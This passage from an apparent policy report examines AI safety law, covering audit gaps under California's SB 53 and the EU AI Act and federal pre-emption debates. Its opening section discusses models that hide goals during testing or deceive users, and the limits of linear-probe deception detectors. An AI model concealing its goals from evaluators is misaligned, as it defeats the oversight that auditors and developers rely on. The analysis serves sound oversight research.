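A more basic objection is that auditors' current access does not let anyone verify some safety claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, distinguish claims that something is present from claims that something is absent. Behavioural tests, which give a model tasks and record its answers, can show that a model can find a software flaw but not that it has no hidden goal. A model that hides its goal during testing leaves the same record as one that never had a hidden goal.

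One paper calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion drawn from it. A fragile claim may still be true. The paper also compares the access needed to check a law's claims with the access outside testers routinely have, on a scale from seeing a model's answers to examining its internal workings. It calls the difference the audit gap, and rates the gap as partly closable for Article 55 of the EU AI Act. It gives SB 53 its worst rating, meaning that checking the law's claims needs access that independent testers do not now have at scale.

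Researchers can sometimes detect a model's deception with methods such as a linear probe, a simple statistical test on the numbers the model produces internally while it answers. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Those experiments needed access to the model's internal activity, which companies seldom give outsiders.

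Even that accuracy would leave an auditor with many false alarms. Suppose a model deceives its users in 1 of every 1,000 responses. In a sample of 100,000 responses, a probe that catches 97 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones would flag 97 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones. Only about 9 per cent of the flagged responses would be deceptive. An auditor could use the probe to choose which responses a person should read, but not to certify that the model was honest. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

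The argument is strongest against audits that claim to certify a model as safe. It applies less to audits of whether a company has complied with SB 53, which requires developers to describe and follow a plan. An auditor can use records and interviews to check whether a company ran a promised study, used 60 participants and waited for the results. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law even when nobody can verify the underlying safety claim. Their objection would apply to California's proposed audits if the state required auditors to certify that a model would not deceive its developer. A sensible audit law would require auditors to report which claims they could check, and with what access. The AI Office is better placed to check claims than any state, because it can request access to a model's source code.

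### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override, or pre-empt, state laws and replace all of these arrangements with a single national law. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to limit state rules on AI. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

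President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to win in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as pre-empted to the extent they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no such power, Broadband Breakfast reported.

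However, legal pressure can lead a state to change its law. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broad 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had decided the case, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to the public.

The proposal closest to SB 53 is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have blocked state laws for three years. The introduced bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. California's panel wants changes in these areas, so the bill could keep the state from strengthening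 its law.

Trahan has since moved towards "floor" pre-emption, which would override only weaker state laws. She may advance the bill without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Her new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors, but she has published only a summary of it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes the floor version more likely than the original, although Trump could veto either.

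Not all states want to regulate catastrophic risk themselves. On 22 November, the National Governors Association asked Congress to let states govern how people use AI in areas they already oversee, and to have Washington handle risks of national and international scope, according to PYMNTS' *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Under that division, the federal government would handle the risks that SB 53 covers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, holds a similar view but plans to reintroduce a state bill requiring safety protocols and incident reports, because Congress has not acted. He told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

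Industry wants one set of rules. Matt Schruers, whose trade group represents technology companies, told the same panel that conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most. That argument is weaker for frontier AI laws than for most laws, because the three states use the same thresholds and nearly the same list of topics, and only large developers have to write a framework.

A federal floor would also require courts to decide when a state law is more protective. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident but does not require an audit. If Congress required yearly audits and allowed 15 days for reports, a developer could argue that New York's law was weaker and no longer applied. Congress could avoid this by having courts compare the laws duty by duty, so that New York's 72-hour deadline and the federal audit requirement would both apply.
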